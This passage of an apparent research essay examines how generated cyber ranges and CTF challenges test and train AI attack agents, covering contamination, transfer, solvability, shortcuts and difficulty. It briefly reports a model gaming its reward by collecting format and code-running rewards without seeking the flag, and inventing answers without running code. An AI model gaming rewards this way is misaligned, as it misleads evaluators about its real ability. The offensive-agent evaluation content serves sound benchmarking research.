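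Another difficulty is that the developer may have withdrawn the older model by the time a newer one has trained on the write-ups. *CyberGym-E2E* left Gemini 3 Pro out of its before-and-after comparison for this reason. The evaluator should test the older model on every set at the start, and save the agent software and machine images so that the newer model can be tested under the same conditions. If she cannot wait for a newer model, she could train one copy of an open model on the write-ups and leave another copy untouched. Comparing the two would show whether randomization stops a model from benefiting from write-ups it was directly trained on, but a model trained repeatedly on a few write-ups may memorize them better than one whose vast training set contained them only once.

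## Experiments that train agents on generated tasks

Even if every test uses a fresh instance, a model may have practised on thousands of others from the same generator. Experiments on games and CTF challenges indicate that this practice can greatly raise an agent's score on new instances. There is less evidence about new network layouts or new vulnerabilities, but most of it suggests that the gains shrink. A secret seed therefore protects against an agent that remembers particular instances, but does little against one that has learned the generator.

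### Learning from generated game levels

The most detailed measurements come from video games. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error, guided by rewards, and in 2018 researchers commonly tested such agents on the same levels they had trained on. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) used separate levels for training and testing. It introduced CoinRun, a game in which a character must get past obstacles to collect a coin. A seed determines each level. Some agents trained on a fixed set of 100 to 16,000 levels, while others got a new random level every time. All agents trained for the same total amount before being tested on unseen levels. Another experiment used random mazes. The table gives the percentage of levels solved.

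| Training levels | CoinRun, training levels | CoinRun, new levels | Mazes, training levels | Mazes, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4% | 66.6% | – | – |
| 1,000 | 97.7% | 84.8% | 92.1% | 68.1% |
| 4,000 | 97.7% | 95.9% | 92.9% | 77.8% |
| 16,000 | 98.0% | 97.8% | 99.2% | 87.5% |
| 64,000 | – | – | 98.6% | 97.7% |
| 128,000 | – | – | 99.1% | 99.1% |
| Unlimited | 98.1% | 98.3% | 98.8% | 99.4% |

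The gap in performance between training levels and new levels nearly closed at 4,000 training levels in CoinRun, but took at least 64,000 in the mazes. It also depended on the learner, and a simpler neural network solved only 87.6% of new CoinRun levels after training on 16,000. There is no general number of instances below which a generator's output is safe to release.

An agent trained on 100 CoinRun levels failed a third of the new levels, which showed that it relied on memory. After training on 16,000 levels, the agent played new levels as well as those it had practised, so testing on new levels no longer revealed any reliance on memory. It had learned CoinRun, as the researchers intended, but its score doesn't measure how well it would play other games.

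*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) extended the experiment to Procgen, a set of 16 generated games. In almost every game, agents trained on few levels relied heavily on memory, and it took up to 10,000 training levels to close the gap between their scores on training levels and new ones. Larger networks did better on new levels, although they presumably had more room to memorize the training levels.

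Cobbe and colleagues also trained agents on levels in a fixed order, sending them back to the first level after each failure. The agents became competent at the first several levels and appeared to be making progress. When the researchers shuffled the order, they found that the agents had learned almost nothing about the game in general. Repeated practice on one fixed cyber range could give a similarly misleading impression of progress.

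These agents started with no knowledge of the games, whereas a language model already knows a good deal about computers, so the level counts do not apply to security tests. Recent work on language models suggests that the variety of training tasks matters as well as their number. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) compared training on 20,000 problems of one kind with training on 20,000 spread over four kinds. Using four kinds improved results on mathematics tests, which were not part of the training. *Procedural Environment Generation for Tool-Use Agents* (2025) generates artificial software tools for a model to practise with. Results on later tests improved with both the number of tools and the number of training tasks.

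*Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) reports preliminary experiments in which training raised agents' scores on the kind of task they practised but lowered their scores in unfamiliar environments. An evaluator who tested the agents only on new instances of the practised task would miss this decline.

### Simulated networks with new layouts

Some researchers train attack agents on simulated networks and test them on different layouts. In *NASimEmu*, Janisch, Pevný and Lisý (2023) describe a simulator in which an agent scans machines, chooses attacks from a fixed list and earns a reward for gaining full control of a machine that holds sensitive data. They trained agents on two layouts and tested them on two others, which differed in size and had an additional network segment.

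One experiment compared two neural networks. The first had a separate input slot for each of up to 30 machines, so what it learned about a machine in one slot did not apply to the same machine in another. The second applied the same rule to every machine. Both did about equally well on the training layouts, but the second did better on new layouts in two versions of the experiment, one that trained on small computer networks and tested on medium-sized ones, and one that did the reverse. Scores on the training and new layouts are not on a common scale, so it is unclear how much either neural network's performance dropped.

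NASimEmu shuffles the identifiers of machines and network segments at the start of every episode to stop agents from memorizing addresses. This surface variation was not enough to make the first agent work well on new layouts. However, that agent was a small neural network trained from scratch, so the result may not apply to language models, which do not have a fixed slot for each machine.

Even the better agent may have relied on a pattern in the generated networks. Every machine with sensitive data ran the database program MySQL, as did some other machines, so an agent that learned to attack machines running MySQL could use that rule in any layout, including new ones. When Janisch and colleagues moved a trained agent to a network of virtual machines, it first broke into a machine without MySQL, then recovered the sensitive data from one that had it. They interpret MySQL as the clue that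 the second machine might be worth attacking. This would be a sensible guess on many real networks, but here the generator guaranteed that the machines with sensitive data ran MySQL.

Agents in other simulator studies also needed varied networks to practise on. *Learning Robust Penetration Testing Policies under Partial Observability* (2025) found that agents trained on a fixed network did poorly on new ones, while agents that got a new network in each episode performed consistently. *Evaluating Generalization Mechanisms in Autonomous Cyber Attack Agents* (2026) cites a similar result for network-defence agents, whose performance dropped significantly on unfamiliar layouts.

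*NASimJax* (2026) trained agents on networks of 16 to 40 machines. It found that training on sparsely connected networks helped them on new networks, including ones more densely connected than any they had trained on. What an agent has learned can therefore still help it after the layout changes, so an evaluator has to measure how much carries over.

### Random-Crypto

In *Improving LLM Agents with Reinforcement Learning on Cryptographic CTF Challenges*, Muzsai, Imolai and Lukács (2025) trained a language model on challenges generated by their software, Random-Crypto, which covers 50 kinds of flawed or simple encryption. For each challenge, the software chooses one kind, draws a key or other settings, encrypts a random flag and uses a language model to write a short background story. One kind shifts each letter by 1 to 25 places, much like the generated picoCTF challenge described earlier.

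Muzsai and colleagues generated 5,000 challenges for training and 50 others, which they checked by hand, for testing. They trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model that could run Python code, only on easy challenges. When trained on harder ones, it succeeded so rarely that it learned to collect the smaller rewards for correctly formatted answers and working code instead of looking for the flag.

At each of 250 training steps, the model made eight attempts at each of four challenges, and the training method favoured the attempts that earned more reward than the others. The model therefore trained on at most about 1,000 of the 5,000 challenges. Roughly a third of the 50 kinds are easy, so that is about 60 challenges per easy kind if the software drew them evenly.

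After training, the model solved 88% to 90% of the new easy challenges at least once in eight attempts. The size of the gain is uncertain because the paper gives two starting points, 10% and 35%. The 10% matches the untrained model's result on all 50 test challenges, which include medium and hard ones, so using it as the baseline would exaggerate the improvement. It also fits poorly with the training records, in which the model initially succeeded in about 10% of single attempts. Both figures could be right for easy challenges only if the model solved a tenth of them every time and the rest never. A rise from 35% to 88% is more plausible and still large.

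The test challenges had new keys, flags and stories, but came from the same 50 kinds as the training challenges. The result shows that training on about 1,000 instances can be enough to raise a small model's score on a new instance of a familiar template, even if the evaluator keeps that instance secret.

The model improved partly by learning to use its tools. At first it often wrote suitable code and then invented an answer without running it. During training, the share of attempts in which code ran without error rose from about 39% to 56%, mostly in the first 30 steps. Correctly formatted answers rose from about 40% to nearly 80% within 50 steps. The success rate on single attempts rose more slowly, from 10% to 30%, which suggests that the model also got better at the challenges themselves.

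Muzsai and colleagues then tried the trained models on 120 picoCTF challenges from six categories, most of them outside cryptography. Two versions, which had received hints during all or part of their training, solved 18%, a gain of 11 percentage points, or about 13 challenges. A third version, trained without hints, gained only one point, even though it had been the most consistent on Random-Crypto. It had solved 24% of the challenges there in at least five of eight attempts, compared with 14% for the other two.

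The trained models also took a multiple-choice cryptography test. The best version answered 19% of the questions correctly at least once in eight attempts, up from 4%. But if each question had one right answer, eight random guesses would have found it about two thirds of the time, even with eight options. The low scores probably reflect the format of the model's answers more than its knowledge of cryptography, so the improvement is poor evidence of transfer.

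### Varied settings and write-ups in CTF-Dojo

*Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* uses 658 existing challenges from a public archive instead of generating new ones. A language model writes the configuration files that turn each challenge into a working environment. The researchers could vary port numbers, file locations, flags, installed packages and irrelevant code between attempts without changing the challenge itself.

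With four attempts per challenge, Qwen3-Coder solved 169 challenges under fixed settings and 211 under varied ones, while DeepSeek-V3 solved 156 and 217. The researchers say the variation prevents overfitting to details of the environment. But the models learned nothing between attempts, so the experiment does not show that varied settings make a trained model more adaptable.

The researchers mention a simpler explanation, which is that some environments may have been faulty. If one configuration is subtly broken, another attempt with different settings may work, and this would also explain why the advantage grew with the number of attempts. Almost all the environments passed automatic checks, but those checks only confirmed that they started and responded, not that the challenge could be solved. An evaluator who compares fixed and varied versions needs to run the reference solution on both,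 or she may credit the agent with greater skill when the varied version succeeded only because the fixed one was broken.

The researchers also tested whether write-ups help. They matched write-ups to 150 challenges, removed the flags and put one write-up in each challenge's prompt. Qwen3-14B had the largest relative gain, 64%, with its success rate rising from 12.9% to 21.1%. Across six models, the average number of solved challenges rose from 168 to 217. If results on the other 508 challenges did not change, the write-ups raised success on those 150 by about 33 percentage points.

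This roughly estimates how much a known procedure helps when only the flag is missing, as at level 1. A model that saw a write-up in training may recall less of it than a model given it in the prompt. Weak models did not gain the most points, although the recall formula predicts that they would if every model could use a write-up equally well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained 10.2 points, more than Qwen3-14B's 8.2, perhaps because stronger models are better at following a write-up.

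The researchers trained models on 486 records of successful attempts, collected partly with the help of the write-ups. Qwen3-32B's success rate rose from 60.0% to 83.5% on InterCode-CTF, from 4.7% to 10.4% on NYU CTF Bench, and from 5.0% to 17.5% on Cybench (equivalent to going from two tasks to seven). Performance increased roughly in line with the number of training records.

The researchers had removed challenges that overlapped with these benchmarks, so recall of the test items alone does not explain the gains. The gains may reflect better security skills, greater familiarity with CTF challenges, or both. The researchers did not compare training on records from varied settings with training on records from fixed settings, so the results do not show whether surface variation helps a model learn something more general.

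### A small study with new vulnerabilities

Wan tried a harder kind of transfer with VAST, the generator that places business workflows in front of known kinds of flaw. Wan trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, another small open model, on 60 records of successful attacks from 37 families of tasks. The test used 33 instances of five systems, generated with different seeds and difficulty settings. The training data excluded these systems and close relatives of their vulnerabilities.

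The untrained model solved none of the 33. One training recipe used 60 records of error-free attacks, and the other replaced 24 of them with attacks in which the agent met an error and corrected it. Wan ran each recipe three times. Models trained on the error-free recipe solved 0, 0 and 5, an average of 1.67. Those trained on the recipe with corrections solved 6, 6 and 2, an average of 4.67.

Every solve, under either recipe, was on one of the five systems. That system accounts for six of the 33 instances and requires the agent to pass through one network to reach another. Three much larger models had solved it in all 18 attempts. Wan therefore does not claim general transfer.

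Training on a generator might still help with new vulnerabilities, despite these failures. Sixty records is a small training set, and a length limit cut many of them off before the final step of the attack. Only 35 of the error-free records and 23 of the mixed set kept that step. The model may have failed on the other systems partly because it had trained on so few complete attacks.

### Holding out seeds, templates and modules

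These studies all tested agents on something new, but they differed in what was new. For example, suppose an agent has trained on many machines from the joinery firm's generator, and the evaluator has kept one of three things out of training.

| Kept out of training | The test environment | What success shows | Closest study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds | The usual layout and known flaws, with new passwords, ports or combinations | The agent does not depend on having seen this instance | CoinRun, Random-Crypto |
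| Templates | Known flaws in a network laid out differently | The agent does not depend on one outline of the attack | NASimEmu |
| Vulnerability modules | The usual layout, with a flaw that no training machine had | The agent can handle a flaw it did not practise on | None alone; VAST changed the flaws and the systems together |

New seeds are the easiest test to produce but also the weakest, because every instance repeats the generator's patterns, such as keeping the backup password in the settings file.

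A new template changes the layout but keeps familiar flaws, while a new module adds an unfamiliar flaw to a familiar layout, so an agent that succeeds on one of these tests may fail the other. An evaluator could separate the effects of layout and flaw by testing familiar and new flaws in both familiar and new layouts. Running the same tests on a model that has not trained on the generator would help check whether some combinations are harder regardless of training.

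Extra seeds cannot make up for a small number of held-out templates or modules. Wan's 33 instances tested transfer to only five systems, so 300 more instances of those five would measure performance on them more precisely but show little about performance on any other system.

Keeping a module out of one training run also does not ensure that a language model has never seen its flaw, because a catalogued flaw may have been in the model's pretraining data. Newly written private modules avoid this problem only while they stay private.

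### What an evaluator can publish

What the evaluator publishes determines which of these tests remain possible. If she publishes the whole generator and keeps only the seeds secret, outsiders can check its code for faults and measure how difficult its instances are. She can also publish a hash of the seeds before the test and the seeds themselves afterwards, so that outsiders can rebuild the instances and confirm that she did not swap them after seeing the results.

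The gain in secrecy is small, because anyone can train a model on as many other instances as they like. *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (2021) describes a competition that used Procgen's public code, where this was acceptable because the goal was to find methods that learn those games well. It is a bigger problem when the score is meant to indicate an agent's ability on other people's networks. Random-Crypto's code is also public, so its new instances cannot show whether a model's skill extends beyond that generator.

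The seeds also have to be long. CoinRun's 2³² possible seeds are enough for a game, but an agent with a copy of a security generator could in principle try every seed until the names and ports matched its target machine, and so get the flag without attacking anything. A much longer random seed prevents this, as does drawing the flag independently of the seed.

A second policy is to publish the generator but keep some vulnerability modules private, as Schreuders and Ardern did for a time with SecGen. This protects the solutions to those modules and lets the evaluator test the agent on flaws it has not practised. Outsiders can still check the rest of the software and compare the results on public and private modules, but they cannot tell whether a private module works, contains a shortcut or is as hard as the evaluator believes. The evaluator could let an independent team inspect the private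 modules under a confidentiality agreement, and could publish the modules after replacing them.

Private modules also become less useful with repeated testing. When a model runs on its developer's servers, those servers receive what the agent reads and the commands it issues. By the coverage formula given earlier, if a slot has four equally likely private modules, ten instances would on average expose about 94% of them. The evaluator therefore needs either the developer's agreement not to train on the records or a steady supply of new modules.

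The third policy is to keep everything private and reuse the same environments, as the UK AI Security Institute does with its cyber ranges. This hides the layout and vulnerabilities as well as the flag, and leaves developers no public generator to train on. Scores are comparable because every model is tested on the same network. However, one detailed write-up, or one set of records in a later model's training data, could reveal the whole route.

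A private range is also the hardest to check from outside. Other researchers cannot run the reference solution, look for an exposed flag or repeat the test on another model, so they must rely on the institute's own checks and descriptions. Outside checking does find mistakes. While building CTF-Dojo, the researchers found four bugs in the public archive they used, even though a team of professors and students actively maintains it. A private range may contain similar faults that only its owner can find.

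## Tests of whether generated environments are solvable and distinct

A generator that changes vulnerabilities and layouts can easily produce environments that nobody can solve. In one experiment, software chained known vulnerabilities at random, and an AI agent with instructions for every step could complete the attack on only 4% of the resulting networks. Choosing compatible vulnerabilities raised this to 60%. Evaluators therefore need to test each environment before using it. But a successful test attack does not rule out an easier route, and a large set of working environments may contain only a few different problems.

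### Why random combinations fail

Suppose the joinery generator chooses the flaws on its two servers independently. The original flaw on *pelham-web* gives the attacker an account there, from which she can log in to *pelham-files*. The generator replaces it with a flaw that only lets her read files. She can still find the backup password, but she cannot use it if *pelham-files* accepts connections only from inside the firm. The full attack is then impossible, even though each flaw works when tested alone.

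An attack path can fail because the first compromise does not give the access that the next step needs. *RangeFactory* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls this an unmet capability dependency. It also describes runtime dependencies, which concern whether an attack still works from the attacker's new position. For example, an attack that requires the target to connect back to the attacker works on a test bench but fails if a firewall between the two machines blocks the connection. The compromised machine may also lack a tool that the next step requires.

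Unsolvable instances lower every agent's score. If 40% of instances are unsolvable, an agent that solves half of the others scores 30%, and a perfect agent scores 60%. Mixing solvable and unsolvable instances also adds to instance variance.

SecGen avoids some of these problems with conflict and dependency rules, but a person has to write the rules for each module.

### Checking the design first

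One approach is to treat the environment as a logic problem and solve it before building anything. In *Automating the Generation of Cyber Range Virtual Scenarios with VSDL*, Costa, Russo and Armando (2020) describe a language in which a designer states what a network must contain and can leave everything else open. The requirements might include a phone with no more than 8 GB of storage, a server with a named vulnerability and a firewall that blocks a certain port.

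The software turns these statements into constraints and passes them to an SMT solver, a program that searches for values that satisfy a set of logical and arithmetic conditions. If the solver finds a solution, the software converts it into scripts that build the machines and networks. If no solution exists, the author's requirements either contradict each other or need more computing resources than she has. She can find out which by running the solver again without the resource limits.

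A solver checks only the constraints it is given. For example, it can guarantee that the file server has a flawed program and that the firewall lets the web server reach the file server. If the attack also needs a connection from the file server back to the web server, the solver won't check for it unless someone has added that constraint.

*Automated Generation of Cybersecurity Exercise Scenarios* (Skandylas and Asplund, 2026) describes software that accounts for the attacker's progress when designing a scenario. It uses Alloy, a tool that finds arrangements, up to a chosen size, that satisfy a set of rules, such as which parts of the network must be present and which may exchange traffic. The software then adds vulnerabilities, each with a list of the capabilities an attacker needs to exploit it and those she gains. It works out everything she could eventually obtain in each part of the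 network and sets goals only from those results.

Skandylas and Asplund borrow the idea of locks and keys from video games to control the order of the attack. A lock is a barrier, and its key is the credential the attacker needs to pass it. In the joinery example, the backup password is the key to the file server. The software first treats every lock as impassable, which divides the network into separate areas. It puts the attacker in one area and hides the key to a neighbouring lock in that same area. It then adds the area behind that lock to those she can reach, and hides the next key somewhere in them. She can therefore always reach a key before she needs it.

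This procedure guarantees a route in the design, but the attacker may not need the keys. The software chooses the final goal's location at random, with weights, from all parts of the network, and the published algorithm does not require the goal to be behind a lock. The invoices could be behind two locks with one seed and in the starting area with another.

Skandylas and Asplund define solvability as requiring both a valid environment and a way to test the running scenario. The test is necessary because their lists of capabilities are assumptions about how real software behaves, and may be wrong or incomplete.

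### Running the whole attack

RangeFactory gets its rules from actual attacks. It starts with 257 existing environments, each containing one publicly documented vulnerability. An AI agent attacks each environment using published instructions, and a separate program checks whether the agent reached a hidden objective. A second agent then tests what the attacker can do with the access gained, for example by making the compromised machine contact another address.

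The result is a record of what the attack requires, what it gives the attacker, the procedure that worked, and the files it used. The software recognizes six capabilities: running commands, reading files, writing files, reaching other machines from the compromised one, finding credentials, and logging in with them. It ignores any capability that an agent inferred but did not test. This process produced usable records for 239 of the 257 environments. The other 18 had missing files or did not work reliably.

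RangeFactory then combines the records using five network templates, each with a public-facing tier, an inner tier and a final tier. It chooses one vulnerability for each tier, working inwards from the public side. After each choice it updates the attacker's capabilities, and it abandons a combination as soon as a requirement is unmet. It also checks the known runtime requirements, such as whether the network's rules allow the connections that an attack needs. It rejected 21,949 of 23,789 proposals before building anything.

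Finally, an agent running DeepSeek-V4-Pro attempts the complete attack on each of the remaining 1,840 networks. It receives the recorded procedures and has up to an hour and 300 turns. The software keeps a network only if the agent reaches a hidden objective on each of the three vulnerable machines, in order. Of the 1,840 networks, 1,148 (62.4%) passed. Building a network and making the first attempt took 16.2 minutes on average, or about 500 hours for all 1,840. At that rate, trying all 23,789 proposals would have taken about 6,400 hours.

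Jiang and colleagues compared four ways of choosing vulnerabilities to measure how much each kind of information helped. They tried 200 proposals with each method, using the same records and templates.

| How the software chose vulnerabilities | Passed environment checks | Agent completed the attack |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 88.5% | 4.0% |
| By matching descriptions of vulnerabilities and services | 91.0% | 13.5% |
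| By matching tested capabilities | 94.0% | 43.5% |
| By matching capabilities and known runtime requirements | 95.0% | 60.0% |

The environment checks confirm that the machines and services are running and that the network connects them as planned. The best method and random choice score almost the same on these checks, because a network can work as planned and still be impossible to attack. Matching capabilities made the largest difference, adding 30 percentage points to the result from descriptions alone.

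With the best method, 190 of the 200 networks passed the environment checks. The agent completed the attack on 89 of them at the first attempt and on 31 more after another agent had diagnosed its mistakes. The other 70, more than a third of those that passed, might be unsolvable, but an evaluator who relied only on the environment checks would have kept them in the test.

This is a reason for caution about the perfect result reported for another generator, *ScenarioForge* (Acosta, Kotal and Piplai, 2026). *ScenarioForge* lets a language model propose an exercise, but accepts only components that match an entry in a catalogue of working software. All 226 scenarios in its dataset passed checks that the network deployed correctly, the services ran and the expected files were in place. The checks also test that permitted connections succeed and that a sample of forbidden ones fail.

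The 226 scenarios contain 867 steps, of which 457 depend on vulnerable software and 410 on generated material such as files and credentials. ScenarioForge can automatically solve some of the steps that depend on generated material, but it leaves steps on vulnerable hosts to participants or separate attack software. ScenarioForge's 100% is therefore more comparable to RangeFactory's 95% for environment checks than to RangeFactory's 60% for completed attacks. The 100% also describes a finished dataset, so newly generated scenarios may not work at the same rate.

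The catalogue seems to help with construction. In a separate test with 50 requests, two language models using ScenarioForge produced a buildable network every time. A leading model writing the specifications directly did so for at most 41 requests, even with detailed guidance.

### Bias from the validating model

Requiring a complete attack to succeed removes broken networks, but also working ones that are too hard for the attacking agent. In the sample of 200, the first attempt failed on 101 networks that had passed the environment checks. The diagnosing agent attributed 77 of these failures to the attacking agent and, judging by the totals, the other 24 to incompatible vulnerabilities. Retries succeeded on 31 of the 77. The other 46 networks were rejected even though the diagnosis had found no fault in them.

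To estimate how many solvable networks the process discards, Jiang and colleagues tested another model, Kimi-K3, on 150 of the networks that DeepSeek-V4-Pro had failed to solve. It solved 12, or 8% (95% confidence interval 4.6% to 13.5%). At that rate, Kimi-K3 would solve about 55 of all 692 rejected candidates. The true number of solvable candidates could be higher, since a third model or a person might solve some that both models missed, so Jiang and colleagues do not label the remaining 138 invalid.

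Keeping only the environments that a validating model solves can inflate scores. Suppose a generator produces 60 easy networks, 30 hard ones and 10 impossible ones. The validating model solves all the easy networks but only 6 of the hard ones, so the evaluator keeps 66. An agent that solves 50% of easy networks and 10% of hard ones would average about 37% on all 90 solvable networks, but about 46% on the 66 kept. The evaluator also discards 24 solvable hard networks, which would be the most useful for testing stronger models later.

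The selection might also favour the validating model and others with similar strengths. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the validator, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, had no trivial advantage because it ranked only third of four models on the finished test. That ranking rules out an advantage large enough to put it first, but it might have ranked lower or scored less on networks selected by another model. Comparing the same four models on networks chosen by each of two validators would settle this better. Until then, an evaluator could accept any network that at least one of several models solves, and ask a person to examine a sample of the rest.

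The bias is probably smaller than it would be if the validating agent had worked without help, because the agent only had to carry out and adapt known procedures. But an attack that succeeds with instructions does not show that an agent without them can find the information it needs.

Wan found such a case while testing additional systems alongside VAST, the business-workflow generator. One system required the attacker to name an internal software module that the system never mentioned. Three models tried 67 different names and failed in all 18 attempts. When Wan added the installed modules to a directory they could read, the models succeeded in all 18. Real hacking occasionally involves guessing hidden names, but an evaluator should know when a test depends on it.

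### Fake flaws in VAST

Every VAST task has to pass four checks. In the joinery firm example, an ordinary customer must be able to use the booking application without seeing anything secret. The reference solution must reach the flag, and an attack that skips a required step must fail. Fixing the flaw must make the reference solution fail without breaking the application.

These checks are stricter than running a reference solution alone, yet Wan withdrew seven topics that had passed all of them. A topic is one kind of flaw in one software and business setting. In an audit dated November 2026, Wan read the code of 12 topics line by line and found that several lacked the flaw they were supposed to contain.

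One generated environment was supposed to let the attacker run commands with full control of a Linux machine, but the program only looked for certain text in the request and replied that the attack had worked. Another was supposed to reproduce a weakness in Kerberos, a widely used login system, but it handed out random tokens and looked them up in a list. A third reported reading a protected file but returned a copy from memory. The reference solution passed because it sent the expected text, and the repair check passed because the repair switched off the reply. An agent could solve such a task by working out what text the program expected, which would be poor evidence that it could exploit the real system.

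Wan kept the other five topics with narrower descriptions. For example, one described as involving a separate internal machine actually used two services in the same program. So none of the 12 topics fully matched its original description. Those descriptions were unusually ambitious about infrastructure, so the rest of VAST may be more accurate. But the audit covered the other 76 topics mainly with an automatic scan for expected program functions and repair switches, along with repeated runs of the four checks. Wan acknowledges that such a scan cannot prove that an attacker's input reaches the flaw. The fake Linux task, for example, did run a command, but a harmless one the attacker could not change.

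After the withdrawals, VAST had 81 topics and 1,387 instances. Wan reran the four checks three times on each of 359 standard specifications, and all passed. The remaining 1,028 instances are variants with other seeds. They had passed earlier, but Wan did not rerun them on the current code. All 359 specifications used seed 7, so the rerun would miss a fault that appears only with certain random values, like the two in picoCTF.

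The audit also came after most of the early experiments, and Wan had to remove the Kerberos topic from the results of those experiments. Wan, who works at the company Scantist, wrote the VAST preprint alone and both built and audited the generator. Wan is unusually open about the faults, but outside researchers would need to repeat the audit to find out how many remain.

### Unintended easier routes

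A reference solution proves that one route works but doesn't rule out others, a limit that Jiang and colleagues state for RangeFactory. In the joinery firm example, a generator might add a print server as background and leave it with a default password and access to the invoices. The reference solution would still succeed because it never touches the print server, so the test would miss this second route.

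If only some instances have a shortcut, they are easier than the rest. In the earlier three-step attack, the agent's success rate was 0.67 for each step and 0.30 overall. If a fifth of instances also contain a one-step shortcut with the same 0.67 success rate, and the agent always tries it instead of the longer route, its average score rises to about 0.37. An evaluator who runs only the reference solution would see no difference between the two kinds of instance.

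Two of VAST's withdrawn topics probably had unintended routes. In one, the repair blocked the reference solution but apparently not a similar request written differently. In the other, one kind of malformed request seemed to bypass the workflow meant to make the task harder. Wan found both by reading the code and did not confirm them by running an attack.

RangeFactory provides a weaker hint. Jiang and colleagues checked 150 accepted networks and found that the original vulnerability still behaved as it should in 146. The agent had still reached every objective in the other four. It may have found another way in, or the vulnerability may have had a different effect from the one recorded.

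Some checks can catch shortcuts automatically. RangeFactory's three hidden objectives reveal when an agent reaches the last machine without passing through the first two. They don't reveal when it enters a machine through an easier flaw than the intended one. ScenarioForge's tests of forbidden connections can find a gap in a firewall. With capability records like those of Skandylas and Asplund, an evaluator could delete the intended flaw and recalculate whether the attacker can still reach the goal. This would find a second route made of known flaws, but not one that depends on a mistake nobody has recorded.

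A tester can look for unknown routes by repairing one intended flaw and letting a capable agent attack the machine anyway. VAST's repair check also repairs a flaw, but it then runs a fixed script that only retries the original route. An agent can try other routes, and if it recovers the flag after the repair, it must have used one of them. In a three-step attack, the tester should repair the flaws one at a time, because an agent that can avoid the second step may still need the first and third.

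An agent's failure to find a shortcut is only limited evidence that none exists. If the agent makes one attempt on each of 60 randomly chosen repaired instances and never gets the flag, the evaluator can be 95% confident that its success rate on such instances is below about 5%. A stronger agent might still find shortcuts that this one missed, so the evaluator should also read the logs of successful runs in the real test, as Milner and colleagues did.

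### Counting distinct environments

RangeFactory's 1,148 validated networks contain 287 distinct attack chains, each an ordered sequence of three vulnerabilities. Each chain appears in four networks that differ in their background machines, with about 7, 12, 31 or 50 machines visible to the agent. The table gives the counts that an evaluator would want reported separately.

| What to count | Number in RangeFactory | What changes from one to the next |
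|---|---|---|
| Network templates | 5 | The layout and its traffic rules |
| Vulnerability records used | 213 | The flaw to exploit at one step |
| Distinct attack chains | 287 | At least one of the three flaws, or their order |
| Instances | 1,148 | The chain or the background machines |

The larger networks take more searching, so the four versions of a chain are useful for studying the effect of size. But all four have the same solution, so 287 write-ups would cover all 1,148 instances. Even 287 overstates the variety, because two chains count as different even if they share two of their three vulnerabilities. Every chain also has three steps in a line, with no branches.

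The 287 chains have 861 places for records, so each of the 213 records appears about four times on average. If each appeared in exactly four chains, write-ups of a random half of the chains would reveal about 94% of the records. An agent that knew those records and could combine them would find little new in the other half. Many of the vulnerabilities come from Vulhub, a public collection, so models may already have seen instructions for exploiting them.

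Counting instances instead of chains also makes results look more precise than they are. Jiang and colleagues treat the chains as the independent units. Under the bound on sampling error given earlier, 287 chains give a margin of ±8 percentage points at 95% confidence. Treating all 1,148 instances as independent would halve the margin to ±4 points, even though the additional instances contain no new attacks.

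The 1,840 candidates consisted of 460 chains in four networks each, and the survivors formed 287 complete groups of four. Jiang and colleagues do not say whether all four versions of every chain passed or failed together, or whether they dropped chains that passed in only some of their networks. The first would be surprising, since retries often changed the result on a single network.

VAST needs the same separation. Wan's warning about "skin-swapping" applies to VAST's own list, which includes ten business settings for one family of flaw, in which a user can reach somebody else's records. The audit withdrew seven topics with 30 instances each, so it removed 210 instances but only seven families. Wan also calls the random surface changes a mitigation, not proof of resistance to contamination. Their variety has not been measured, and Wan did not test whether models had memorized any tasks.

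Skandylas and Asplund make a related criticism of an earlier generator, Cyexec\*, which rearranges prewritten scenario fragments. They argue that reshuffling these fragments limits what people can learn from the extra scenarios. Their own software also varies the contents of each part of the network, and they have released 100,000 sample networks. But the software supports only two general network designs, and the total alone is not enough to tell how many of the samples require different attacks.

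A more direct test of whether two instances are distinct is to give an agent the write-up of one and see how much it helps on the other. The write-up should help almost as much as one for the second instance itself if the two are versions of the same RangeFactory chain with different background machines, and much less if they are chains with no vulnerability in common. Wan's experiment with an explanation of VAST's shared workflow comes close to this test. The same explanation improved at least one model's results in all ten families of vulnerability, so the families had much more in common than their separate names suggest.

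## Keeping difficulty comparable across instances

RangeFactory's benchmark puts each attack chain into four networks of different sizes, so researchers can measure how much the surrounding network alone affects difficulty. When the network grew from about 7 visible machines to about 50, success rates fell by roughly ten percentage points for each of four models, although the three vulnerabilities stayed the same. Other changes had much larger effects. In VAST, extra workflow steps reduced one model's solves from seven out of nine to none. Evaluators who give every model new instances therefore have to keep such differences small, or measure them, before comparing scores.

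### Network size, chain length and information

Jiang and colleagues ran each model once on each of the 1,148 networks, with up to 300 turns and one hour per run. They told the agents which services to attack, which catalogued vulnerability each service had and which credentials the agents would need. The table gives the percentage of runs that reached the final objective. The last column gives the median number of tool calls (commands and other actions) in the smallest and largest networks.

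| Model | 7 machines | 12 machines | 31 machines | 50 machines | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 60.8% | 57.3% | 53.9% | 50.2% | 104 to 177 |
| GLM-5.2 | 46.1% | 42.8% | 39.4% | 36.0% | 110 to 189 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 40.9% | 37.6% | 34.1% | 30.6% | 114 to 198 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 29.0% | 25.8% | 22.5% | 19.2% | 70 to 106 |

The models ranked in the same order at every size. Tool calls rose by 51% to 74%, and median running time by 71% to 84%. In the largest networks, the median run of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro took about an hour, so the time limit probably cut many of their runs short. With a longer limit, success might have fallen less.

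Jiang and colleagues caution that the drops could be due to chance, because their method gives each model a margin of ±16 points. That method is very conservative. An ordinary calculation would give margins of about ±8 points or less, even if results on the small and large versions of a chain were unrelated, and all four drops would then be statistically significant.

The published figures are not quite consistent. The networks are split equally among the four sizes, so the average of a model's four rates should equal its overall rate. For GPT-5.6-Luna, the average is 24.1%, but the overall rate is 23.5%. The twelve drops from one size to the next are also all between 3.2 and 3.7 points. Single runs should vary more than that, especially as the first increase added only about 5 machines and the others about 19. Larger networks are plausibly harder, but somebody should repeat the experiment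 before relying on the exact numbers.

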